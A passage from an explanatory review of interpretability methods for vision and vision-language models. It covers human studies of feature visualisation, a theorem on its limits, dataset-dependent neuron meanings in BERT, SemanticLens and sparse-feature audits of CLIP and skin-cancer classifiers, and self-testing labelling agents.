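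Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others. They also tested sparse features instead of neurons, so that each unit would be closer to a single concept. A participant saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. One task was to click where in a new photograph the feature would respond, and the other was to describe the feature in a few words.

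The score for a click depends on where its heatmap value $v$ ranks. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than $v$, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. For example, if 60% of the pixels have below-average activation and the click lands on a spot with higher activation than 90% of all pixels, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3/0.4 = 0.875$. The researchers judged the descriptions by how closely they matched the image regions that activate the feature most, and by how much different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. They also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

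After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 answers remained. The table gives the median scores for five models of similar size. The supervised model learned from labelled ImageNet images, and the two DINO models learned from images without labels or language.

| Model | Location of the feature (%) | Fit of the descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
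| Supervised vision transformer | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

CLIP's features were harder to understand than the supervised model's by every measure. They were still meaningful, since CLIP's 79.7% is well above 50% and the fit for mismatched descriptions and images averages only 0.19. The confidence ratings are a reason to worry about relying on a reader's judgement, because people felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and whose meaning they agreed on least.

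The measured fit of the descriptions depends on the CLIP model used to compute their similarity to the images, but Colin and colleagues got similar results with six other models. A more serious limitation for audits is their choice of features. They took the three most important features for classifying each of 559 ImageNet photographs, which are unlikely to include features for religions, ethnic groups or illegal immigration. Participants also saw the synthetic picture and the photographs together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

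### How a network processes its own visualisations

People might do badly with synthetic pictures because the pictures look strange, even if they accurately show what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined the network without involving people. If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

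They tested this on the output units of Inception V1, since each of these is meant to respond to one known class. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and recorded the activations in every layer. They also recorded the activations for photographs, leaving out those that the network misclassified.

They compared two images at a given layer by computing the rank correlation between the layer's activations for each. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.

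Photographs of unrelated things also share some activations, because many have blue sky or straight edges in them. The correlations therefore need a scale. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class at some layer, $r_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ that between a visualisation and photographs of its own class. The normalised similarity is

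$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that, as the network processes them, a visualisation of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as the photographs resemble each other. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. With made-up correlations of 0.30 for the same class, 0.10 for different classes and 0.12 for the visualisation, the value is 0.1.

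The normalised similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference would be harmless in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, since nobody expects a synthetic picture to have the texture of a photograph. But the low values continue into layers that earlier work describes as detecting parts of objects.

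An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed because they are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the ImageNet classes, and ordinary models are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on them. NINCO contains only things outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still processed much more alike than visualisations and photographs had been in the ImageNet comparison, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content is therefore not enough to explain the failure, although visualisations may be even further from ordinary photographs than NINCO's pictures are.

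Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this for the route through the network, but the conclusion is probably too strong for an auditor who only wants a label for the unit. The rise in the last third of the layers suggests that the network ends up treating the synthetic cat somewhat like a cat, and a person may get the right label from it even if the route was unusual. The 82% in the first human experiment shows that synthetic pictures carry some information about natural images. The check covers one visualisation method and the output units of one network, and results for CLIP might differ.

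Passing the check would not prove a picture reliable either. Suppose all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and a unit has learned to detect the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs and so pass the check. An auditor would then think the unit detects cows and miss the kind of shortcut that audits should find.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal about a function

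The other argument from the same paper does not depend on any particular network. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an activation between 0 and 1. Feature visualisation looks for the input with the highest activation, and researchers often add the input with the lowest. The proof is generous to the method, because it assumes that the search succeeds completely. The auditor knows exactly where $f$ is highest, where it is lowest and what values it takes there:

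$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

The auditor then uses some rule $D$ to predict $f(x)$ for every other input from these four facts. The rule can be anything, including an experienced person's judgement. One simple rule ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$. Its error is never more than half the distance between the highest and lowest values.

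The theorem is that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$, there is a function $f'$ with the same four facts for which

$$\max_x \bigl|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Let $x$ be the share of a picture that writing covers, and suppose that a unit's activation depends on nothing else. Two possible units are

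$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0.02x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.01 + 1.98(x - 0.5) & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1.98x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.99 + 0.02(x - 0.5) & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the activations of two units depend on $x$, the fraction of a picture covered by writing, and both increase throughout from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. Feature visualisation gives the same two pictures for both units, one without writing and one full of it. But when writing covers half the picture, the first unit has an activation of 0.01 and the second 0.99. Somebody worried about typographic attacks needs to know which unit the model has, and cannot learn this from the pictures.

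Any rule receives the same facts for both units, so it has to make the same prediction $y$ for $x = 0.5$. The two errors, $|y - 0.01|$ and $|y - 0.99|$, add up to at least 0.98, and one of them must therefore be at least 0.49. The midpoint guess, $y = 0.5$, is wrong by exactly 0.49 in both cases. Replacing 0.01 and 0.99 with values still closer to 0 and 1 pushes the unavoidable error as near to 0.5 as one likes. (The functions in the published proof have flat stretches and reach the limit exactly.)

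An auditor also cannot answer the easier question of whether the activation at $x = 0.5$ is closer to the highest value or to the lowest, because it is closer to the lowest for the first unit and to the highest for the second.

Knowing more about the function could help, and Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much an auditor would have to know. For each of several classes of function, they asked whether the four facts allow an exact prediction, an approximate one, or at least a correct judgement of whether the value is nearer the top or the bottom. None of these is possible if the function can be anything at all, or if it is known only to be a neural network, a neural network trained on data, or a function made of straight pieces. The same is true of functions that only ever rise or only ever fall, as the example shows.

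Convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, also fail all three tests, although the guaranteed error shrinks from half of the range to a quarter. Even affine functions, whose graph is a straight line or a flat plane, fail when they have more than one input. For example, $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a lowest value of 0 at the point $(0,1)$ and a highest value of 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ they equal 1 and 0. Only affine functions with a single input and functions that never change pass all three tests. An image has many thousands of inputs, so neither exception is of practical use.

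The one intermediate case is when the auditor knows a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall, called a Lipschitz constant. Even then, the four facts do not in general allow exact or approximate predictions, but if the limit is low enough, they can show whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom of the function's range. The two example functions have slopes of up to 1.98. If the auditor knew that no slope exceeds 1.2, the value at $x = 0.5$ would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and values would be clearly low near one end and clearly high near the other.

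Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have lower limits of this kind. Consistent with the theory, participants in the 2023 comparison of nine models did much better with synthetic pictures from a robust ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, though photographs still helped them far more.

The theorem also applies to dataset examples. Two simple functions can agree on the five or ten top-ranked photographs and differ on everything else, so these photographs constrain the rest of the function no more than one optimised image does. Information about the middle of the range would narrow the possibilities, which is a reason to sample images at every level of activation, as Goh and colleagues did for a few neurons in CLIP.

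### Neurons that seem to change meaning with the dataset

Photographs pass the test of the network's layers because they are natural images. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the collection. The clearest demonstration of this weakness comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran over 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They then read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

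The sentences that most activate neuron 221 follow a different pattern in each of three text collections. Among questions from the website Quora, they ask about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash for example. Among Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, they start with a date and report an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they describe people pulling things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. An auditor with only one of these collections would have had a clear and consistent description of the neuron that was wrong for the other two.

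To see how common this is, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

The annotators also read the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, and both found a pattern in 82% of those sets. Random directions have themes as often as neurons do, so a convincing theme among a neuron's top examples is not evidence that the model uses the neuron for that theme.

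Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's space, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell from a sentence's position which collection it came from. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore come from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction within a region tend to resemble each other. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

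They distinguish directions along which a concept becomes steadily more common throughout the model's space from directions along which this is true only within a single dataset. Top examples from one dataset are not enough to tell the two apart. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets, and give the same advice to people who use such directions to measure or reduce bias.

BERT processes only text, and none of these studies repeated the experiment on CLIP, but the same conditions could easily arise there. CLIP also places similar inputs close together, and many researchers examine it with ImageNet, although it learned from a much wider range of images on the web. If an auditor's collection contains few pictures about religion or politics, the neuron that responds to both "Terrorism" and "Islam" may seem to respond to something else.

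The same problem affects the human studies of CLIP. Participants judged photographs from ImageNet, so a high score shows only that they understood what a unit does on ImageNet images.

### Typical units, exploratory use and newer methods

The theorem guarantees that a misleading function exists for every rule, but not that training tends to produce such functions. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and leave open how often real units behave that way, because answering that would require knowing much more about what training produces. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn.

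They also see no conflict with the finding that people predicted activations better than chance. A person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit the units of Inception V1. But for every unit it suits, another possible unit has the same pictures and would mislead the same person, and nobody knows in advance which kind they are looking at.

The human studies are better evidence about typical units. They show that pictures help people tell a unit's extremes apart but are much less useful just below the top of its range, where synthetic pictures barely helped participants. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows someone to know accurately how a unit behaves at its extremes without knowing how it behaves between them. Even for typical units, then, pictures help more with the easy task of telling extremes apart than with the finer distinctions that matter in an audit.

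If the theory is right, people should also find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1, using scores of how well people understood each one. They further optimised photographs that already activated a unit strongly, and measured how sharply the optimisation path changed direction. The less the path turned in its first steps, the better people had understood the unit (rank correlation −0.36). But a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

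They recommend feature visualisation for exploration, where a picture suggests a hypothesis about a unit, but advise against using it to confirm that hypothesis. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. The combination does not automatically improve understanding. In the covering task, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures did no better than those who saw only one kind. The combination may instead be useful because an auditor can check one kind of picture against the other.

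The owner of a model can alter it so that its neurons' pictures, synthetic or natural, are misleading while its ordinary behaviour hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore do not consider feature visualisation reliable when a regulator or other outsider audits a model.

Most of the experiments used a visualisation method from 2017, and a newer one might do better. Görgün and colleagues optimise an image so that its activations follow the same distribution as those of real images, whereas older methods mostly match simple statistics such as the mean and variance. In a study with 58 people, participants found the results easier to connect with a given label or set of images than the output of earlier methods, and could more easily say what they showed. This is evidence that the pictures are easier to understand, but testing whether they help people predict what a unit does would need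 a task like the ones above. Görgün and colleagues leave the extension to CLIP's vision transformers to future work.

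## Audits with sparse features, including a skin-cancer example

Human judgements of units are imperfect and expensive, so researchers use other models for much of this work. A CLIP-type model or an AI agent names each unit from the images that activate it most, and a separate calculation estimates how much the unit contributes to an answer. Some researchers have also moved from neurons to sparse features, because many neurons are polysemantic. These audits make almost no use of synthetic images from feature visualisation, but the labels still come from dataset examples.

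### Searching a whole model by concept

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label the neurons of image classifiers in this way. They chose real images over synthetic ones because synthetic images often look unlike anything in the model's training data. SemanticLens works in four steps:

1. Find the photographs that activate a neuron most (30 per neuron for ImageNet), and use an attribution method to crop each one to the region that caused the activation.
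2. Embed every crop with a CLIP-type model $F$ and average the results. For neuron $k$ with examples $E_k$, this gives $\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$.
3. Embed a search term such as "palm tree" with the same model. The neuron's score is $\cos(\vartheta_{\text{term}}, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$, where the second term comes from an empty prompt and corrects for the similarity that the images have to any text at all.
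4. Use the attribution method again to compute how much the neuron contributed to a particular prediction.

To label a neuron instead of searching for one, the auditor scores it against a list of terms and uses the highest-scoring term as the label. If no term scores higher than the empty prompt, the neuron stays unlabelled and a person has to look at its examples.

A search for "person" in ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, found a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributes to the class "steel drum". Goh and colleagues had to go through CLIP's neurons by hand to find such associations, but here a typed query is enough. However, a query finds only what the auditor thinks to search for. The unlabelled neurons are more useful for finding unexpected associations. Dreyer and colleagues found that those that mattered for the class "ox" included neurons for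 Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur in ImageNet's pictures of oxen.

They then tested whether these neurons predict the model's behaviour. They generated pictures of Indian people, palm trees or carts, without an ox, and compared the model's "ox" scores for these with its scores for real photographs of oxen. When the pictures contained only one cue, the two sets of scores were easy to tell apart (ROC-AUC above 0.98). When they contained all three, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's five most likely classes for over half of the pictures. An older classifier, VGG-16, has no palm-tree neuron that matters for oxen, and it reacted much less to the pictures with palm trees. This agreement between neurons and outputs in two models is better evidence than the label alone.

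The group extended the check to 26 other ImageNet classes and found that every class relied on at least one neuron for a background or spurious cue, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African American person for "steel drum". How serious this looks depends on which concepts the auditors listed as valid. Their valid concepts for the red fox include "running through snow", so snow can count as a valid cue for the fox but a spurious one for the shovel.

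### Rulers and plasters in skin-cancer pictures

The clearest example of a repair with SemanticLens is that of a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time. Dreyer and colleagues used these signs as search terms, along with features that earlier work had identified as misleading, including hairs, rulers, plasters, ink marks and red skin. They computed the embeddings with WhyLesionCLIP, the medical model that Hufe and colleagues later defended against diagnoses written in images.

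The network had neurons for genuine clinical signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but also for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bar of a ruler. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", and rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". A model like this may do well on a test set whose photos come from the same clinics, but fail where doctors photograph lesions differently.

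The group tried two repairs. In the first, they set 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output to zero. In the second, they used the neurons' dataset examples to find training pictures with rulers, plasters or red skin, removed these pictures, and retrained the network while pasting such marks onto random pictures. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean test pictures. The largest gain was for melanoma, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

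When the researchers added the marks to clean test pictures, however, only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three. Pruning barely helped. With a red tint, for example, the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma pictures still fell by more than 20%. This drop is odd, because a model that takes red skin as a sign of a harmless lesion should get more of the harmless ones right when they turn redder. Either the tint also affects the network in other ways, or the neuron's label describes its role only roughly.

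The auditors already knew which marks to look for, so they could have pasted rulers and plasters onto test pictures without examining any neurons. The neurons mainly helped them find the affected training pictures, which was necessary for the successful repair.

### From neurons to sparse features in CLIP

Anthropic reported in May 2024 that it had used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Although it had trained the autoencoders on text alone, some of the features also responded to images. One responded both to backdoors in computer code and to images of gadgets with hidden cameras. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of a worrying feature, since a model can represent lying, for example, without telling lies.

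An audit therefore has to measure what a feature does to the output. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this for CLIP in *From What to How*. They trained dictionaries of 30,000 features, at most 64 of which can be active for any picture, on ImageNet, using the class token after the last layer of CLIP's vision transformers. They labelled each feature from its strongest examples with the SemanticLens method, using the class names of a larger version of ImageNet as the list of terms.

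To measure a feature's effect, let $y$ be CLIP's score for a picture and a text (their cosine similarity) and $a_j$ the activation of feature $j$. The relevance of the feature is the amount by which the score would fall if the activation were zero. A gradient approximates this for all the features at once:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Let $x$ be the embedding of the picture, $t$ that of the text and $v_j$ the direction in which the feature moves the picture's embedding. If one also neglects a small constant in CLIP's last normalisation step, the formula becomes

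$$R_j \approx c_j\, a_j\,\bigl[\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\bigr]$$

where $c_j$ is a positive scaling factor. The subtraction is there because CLIP compares only directions. If the embedding already points towards the text, a feature has to point there more strongly to raise the score any further. As a made-up example, suppose that the score $y$ is 0.30 and that $\cos(v_j,x)$ is 0.5, so the second term is 0.15. A feature with $\cos(v_j,t) = 0.25$ then raises the score, but one with 0.10 lowers it, although it too points slightly towards the text.

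The older technique, the logit lens, uses only $\cos(v_j,t)$, so it would count both features as evidence for the class regardless of how active they are in the picture.

Like neurons, sparse features may activate strongly without influencing the answer. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pictures from 100 classes by setting the ten most relevant features to zero one after another and recording how far the score fell. They also started with every feature at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. Rankings based on gradients gave the best results overall. Ranking features by activation alone did much worse, and in the two largest models some highly active features did not contribute to the score or even lowered it. An auditor who reads only the most active features may therefore study some that have no effect on the answer.

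The check depends on estimating relevance with pictures of the class in question. When the researchers used randomly chosen pictures instead, every ranking that uses such pictures became much worse. A feature's importance is not fixed, so an auditor cannot look it up once for all uses of the model.

Most of the dictionary was also hard to interpret. Of the 17,455 features in ViT-L/14 that were active on at least 20 pictures, most scored low on clarity, the measure that Liu and colleagues later used to find attention heads for writing. Stronger features tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75), so the features that matter most to the output are more likely to be interpretable, but an auditor can't assume that any particular one is.

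### Sorting CLIP's mistakes by cause

With a measure of relevance, one can look for features that matter more than they should. Dreyer and colleagues did this for CLIP ViT-B/16 on a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures:

1. For each class, compute every feature's relevance on about 200 pictures that belong to the class, and record the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
2. Collect pictures from other classes that nevertheless get a high score for this one.
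3. On these pictures, compute $z = (R_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$ and flag features with $z$ above 3 that are active on at least ten pictures.
4. Have a person look at the flagged features and the pictures that activate them.

The search produced 232 cases of four kinds. Some class names have two meanings, such as "crane", and some are compound nouns that CLIP partly misreads, such as "Egyptian cat". In the other two kinds, CLIP responded to writing in the picture or to something that tends to appear with the object. The researchers then measured how well CLIP separates real members of the class from the misleading pictures, and whether it does better when the class name is put into templates such as "an image of a …" or when ImageNet's longer class descriptions are used. The last three columns show the change in ROC-AUC.

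| Cause of the mistake | Cases | Templates | Longer class names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word with two meanings | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cue | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Rewording the prompt fixes mistakes caused by ambiguous language and helps somewhat against writing in the image. It does nothing about spurious cues, presumably because these come from what CLIP has learned about the pictures, not from the class name. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings coped better with ambiguous words and with writing, since it does not use the text encoder, but spurious cues misled it more easily.

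The second step of the procedure uses only CLIP's outputs, so anyone could collect wrong pictures with high scores without a dictionary. The features then sorted these pictures into groups with a common cause, which is useful when there are thousands of them. They also revealed errors caused by writing in the pictures, though nobody had added words to a picture or asked about writing. This is closer to what OpenAI hoped for in 2021 than the way its own team found the weakness.

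### Red skin as a sign of a harmless lesion

The same study includes a second skin-cancer audit, this time of a multimodal model. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's image embeddings to separate 3,629 pictures of melanoma from 4,000 of other lesions. Many developers use CLIP-type models this way, as ready-made image encoders for their own small classifiers.

Two of the sparse features that contributed most to the classifier's answers responded to a red or pink background. To test whether the classifier relied on the colour itself, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test pictures. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion is not melanoma. Missing a melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm, and the classifier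 would miss about 20 more in every 100 patients with melanoma if their photographs came out this red.

For the repair, the researchers used one of the two features to pick out non-melanoma pictures in which it was very active and others in which it was weak. The difference between the average embeddings of the two sets gave a direction $u$ for redness. They then trained a new classifier on altered embeddings

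$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Redness in the training data now varied at random, so it no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. After this, the red tint lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6, and the loss shrank further with larger values of $\alpha$.

The new classifier still uses the feature, counting it slightly in favour of melanoma. The researchers consider this legitimate if the feature responds to the colour of the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. Pruning the feature would have removed that information too. In both skin-cancer audits, the repair that worked was training the model on varied examples of the misleading cue.

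This is one of the few cases so far where researchers traced a fault in a CLIP-type model from a unit to its label, then to its effect on the output, and finally to a measured repair. An output test would probably have found the fault too, because the SemanticLens audit had already listed red skin among the known artefacts and tinting a photograph takes one line of code. But with the dictionary, researchers could change redness directly in the embeddings, without editing thousands of medical pictures.

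### Agents that test their own labels

The labels in these studies are based on the 20 or 30 strongest examples. In the melanoma network, the twentieth-strongest picture still reached over 40% of a neuron's maximum activation on average, so the labels don't describe what causes weaker activations. The Africa neuron in CLIP showed how misleading this can be. A CLIP-type model also assigns the labels, and it may share the faults of the model being examined. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous words may affect their labeller. For example, if the strongest pictures for a feature all contain the written word "apple", a labeller that can read may name the feature after the fruit.

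One way to test a label is to change the pictures and see whether the activation follows. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024, automates this. It is a multimodal language model that writes and runs small programs. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of it to label sparse features, and gives it tools to

- fetch the real images that activate the feature most,
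- generate new images from a text description,
- edit existing images according to an instruction, and
- run any image through the network and get back the activation and a map of where it occurs.

The agent forms a hypothesis from the top examples, tests it with one to three new or edited images at a time, and revises it after each test. It must settle on a description within 25 rounds. If the strongest images for a feature show dogs on lawns, the agent can generate a lawn without a dog and a dog on a beach. It can then compare the two activations to see whether the feature responds to the dog, the lawn or the combination, which more images of dogs on lawns could not show.

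Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a successor, SAIA, that looks for shortcuts and biases and also checks its own conclusions. For each check, a separate language model describes two sets of pictures and an image generator draws them. Every picture contains the object, but only the first set has the suspected cue, so if the conclusion is right, the first set should score high and the second low. If the audited model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA goes back to testing. In one run, it had concluded that a model recognises teddy bears by an educational setting. The highest-scoring pictures in the check showed a child handling the bear, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to interaction with a child. It can go through up to ten cycles but usually stops after two to four.

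The agent, SAIA, found that CLIP's vision transformer recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. That reliance would be dangerous in a car if the detector overlooks people who cross elsewhere. To measure the agent's reliability, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted fault, including reliance on colour, background and demographic traits. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for the cue, and lowers the score when the cue is missing. One responds more strongly to a suit when a woman is wearing it. SAIA did significantly better on these models than agents that do not check their conclusions, and it improved from round to round. Because each planted fault comes from a separate component with a clear effect, it is probably easier to identify than a fault a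 model picks up in training.

SAIA works on any model that gives images a score, so it does not need a neuron or a sparse feature. In the teacher and pedestrian cases, it used the images with the highest output scores. Its success is good evidence for combining dataset examples with experiments, but little evidence for examining hidden units. The agent also depends on its image generator. If the generator changes people's clothes or age whenever it changes the background, the scores will reflect all of these changes, not just the background.

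### What the dictionary leaves out

The agents can correct a wrong label, but they cannot find a feature that the dictionary lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/16 left 22% of the variation in the image embeddings unexplained. Nobody knows whether that remainder contains a bias or a weakness. A dictionary's contents also depend on its size, how strictly it limits the number of active features, its random initialisation and its training images. Dreyer and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, so it is good for finding mistakes about cranes and cats but may be poor at finding biases about religion or nationality.

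A feature dictionary may also stop fitting a model after fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in the usual way and applied the old dictionary to the result. The unexplained share rose to 128%, so the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than no reconstruction at all. Only 19% of the original features were still active on the same pictures. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the model's concepts, but the evidence does not establish this, because a dictionary that no longer fits the model cannot show whether a concept has gone or has only moved to another direction.

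Their own method, SAE-FT, keeps the dictionary valid by using it during fine-tuning. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in a picture's embedding and $\Delta s$ the change in its sparse features, which the decoder $W_d$ turns back into a change of the embedding. The training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,\lvert s_k\rvert$$

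The first penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express. In the second, $s_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ after fine-tuning, $p$ is the number of features, and $m_k$ is 1 if the feature was active for this picture in the original model and 0 otherwise. The model may therefore strengthen or weaken features it already used for a picture, but it is penalised for activating new ones. For example, when the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, the fine-tuned model corrected this by making its pirate-ship feature stronger than its schooner feature, which stayed active.

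The table compares the methods. The second column shows average accuracy on four image collections that differ from ImageNet's photographs, such as sketches and unusually hard pictures.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on altered data (%) | Variation the dictionary misses (%) | Original features kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 22 | 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 128 | 19 |
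| Penalty on any change ($L_2$) | 82.8 | 64.5 | 23 | 67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 25 | 78 |

SAE-FT is much more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, but a plain penalty on the size of the change, which uses no dictionary, does almost as well. Morelli and colleagues call the difference marginal. SAE-FT had a clearer lead on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7, although its results varied by 1.6 points between runs. The main benefit of the dictionary is that a developer can see which features became stronger or weaker.

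That could help in an audit, for example to check whether fine-tuning on hospital pictures has strengthened a feature for plasters. The main experiments measure only accuracy, and do not test social bias or typographic attacks. Because the method is designed to preserve what the original model learned, it might well preserve that model's biases too.

For an auditor, the result for ordinary fine-tuning matters more than the gains from SAE-FT. Companies usually adapt a CLIP-type model to their own data before using it, and a feature list compiled for the original release may then no longer describe the model in use. The auditor would have to train and label a new dictionary and repeat the ablations, or else test the model's outputs, which takes the same effort before and after fine-tuning.

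## Models that combine image and text in one answer

The dictionaries described above suit CLIP, whose image encoder receives only the picture. A unit in this encoder responds to a photograph in the same way whatever labels the user supplies, so the unit can be described by a collection of photographs. A generative vision-language model turns the picture and the question into one sequence of tokens (small pieces of image or text) and processes them together. A unit in its later layers may respond to something in the picture, to a word in the question, or only to a combination of the two.

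### Why one picture cannot describe such a unit

Let $a(I,T)$ be the activation of the unit for the picture $I$ and the text $T$. Feature visualisation has to fix the text and then look for

$$I^{*}_{T} = \arg\max_{I}\,\bigl(a(I,T) - R(I)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the usual penalty on unnatural images. Each text may give a different picture. As an invented example, suppose that a unit in a medical model signals a conflict between an X-ray and the doctor's notes. Let $i$ be 1 if the X-ray shows a cloudy lung and 0 if not, let $t$ be 1 if the notes mention a cough and 0 if not, and let $a = |i - t|$. With empty notes, the optimised picture shows a cloudy lung. With notes that mention a cough, it shows a clear one. An auditor who makes only the first picture will label the unit "cloudy lung" and expect it to respond to a coughing patient with a cloudy lung, for whom its activation is zero.

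Optimising the text as well is awkward, because words come from a fixed list and cannot change in small steps as pixels do.

Dataset examples work better, since an auditor can collect image-text pairs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* for features of the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model. They could interpret activations on words directly, but called those on image tokens "opaque". Gemma compresses 4,096 image patches into 256 tokens, so the team had to compute separate maps of the image encoder's attention to guess which part of the picture a token represents.

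Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tested whether the accompanying text helps to name sparse features of LLaVA-NeXT. An earlier method showed a labelling model the five pictures that activate a feature most, with the patches that do not activate it blacked out. Lanza and colleagues added the question and answer belonging to each picture. CLIP ranked 45% of the new descriptions as the best match for the pictures they came from, compared with 15% for the earlier method. The new method also produced fewer visual descriptions, so each was ranked against fewer alternatives, which may explain part of the gain.

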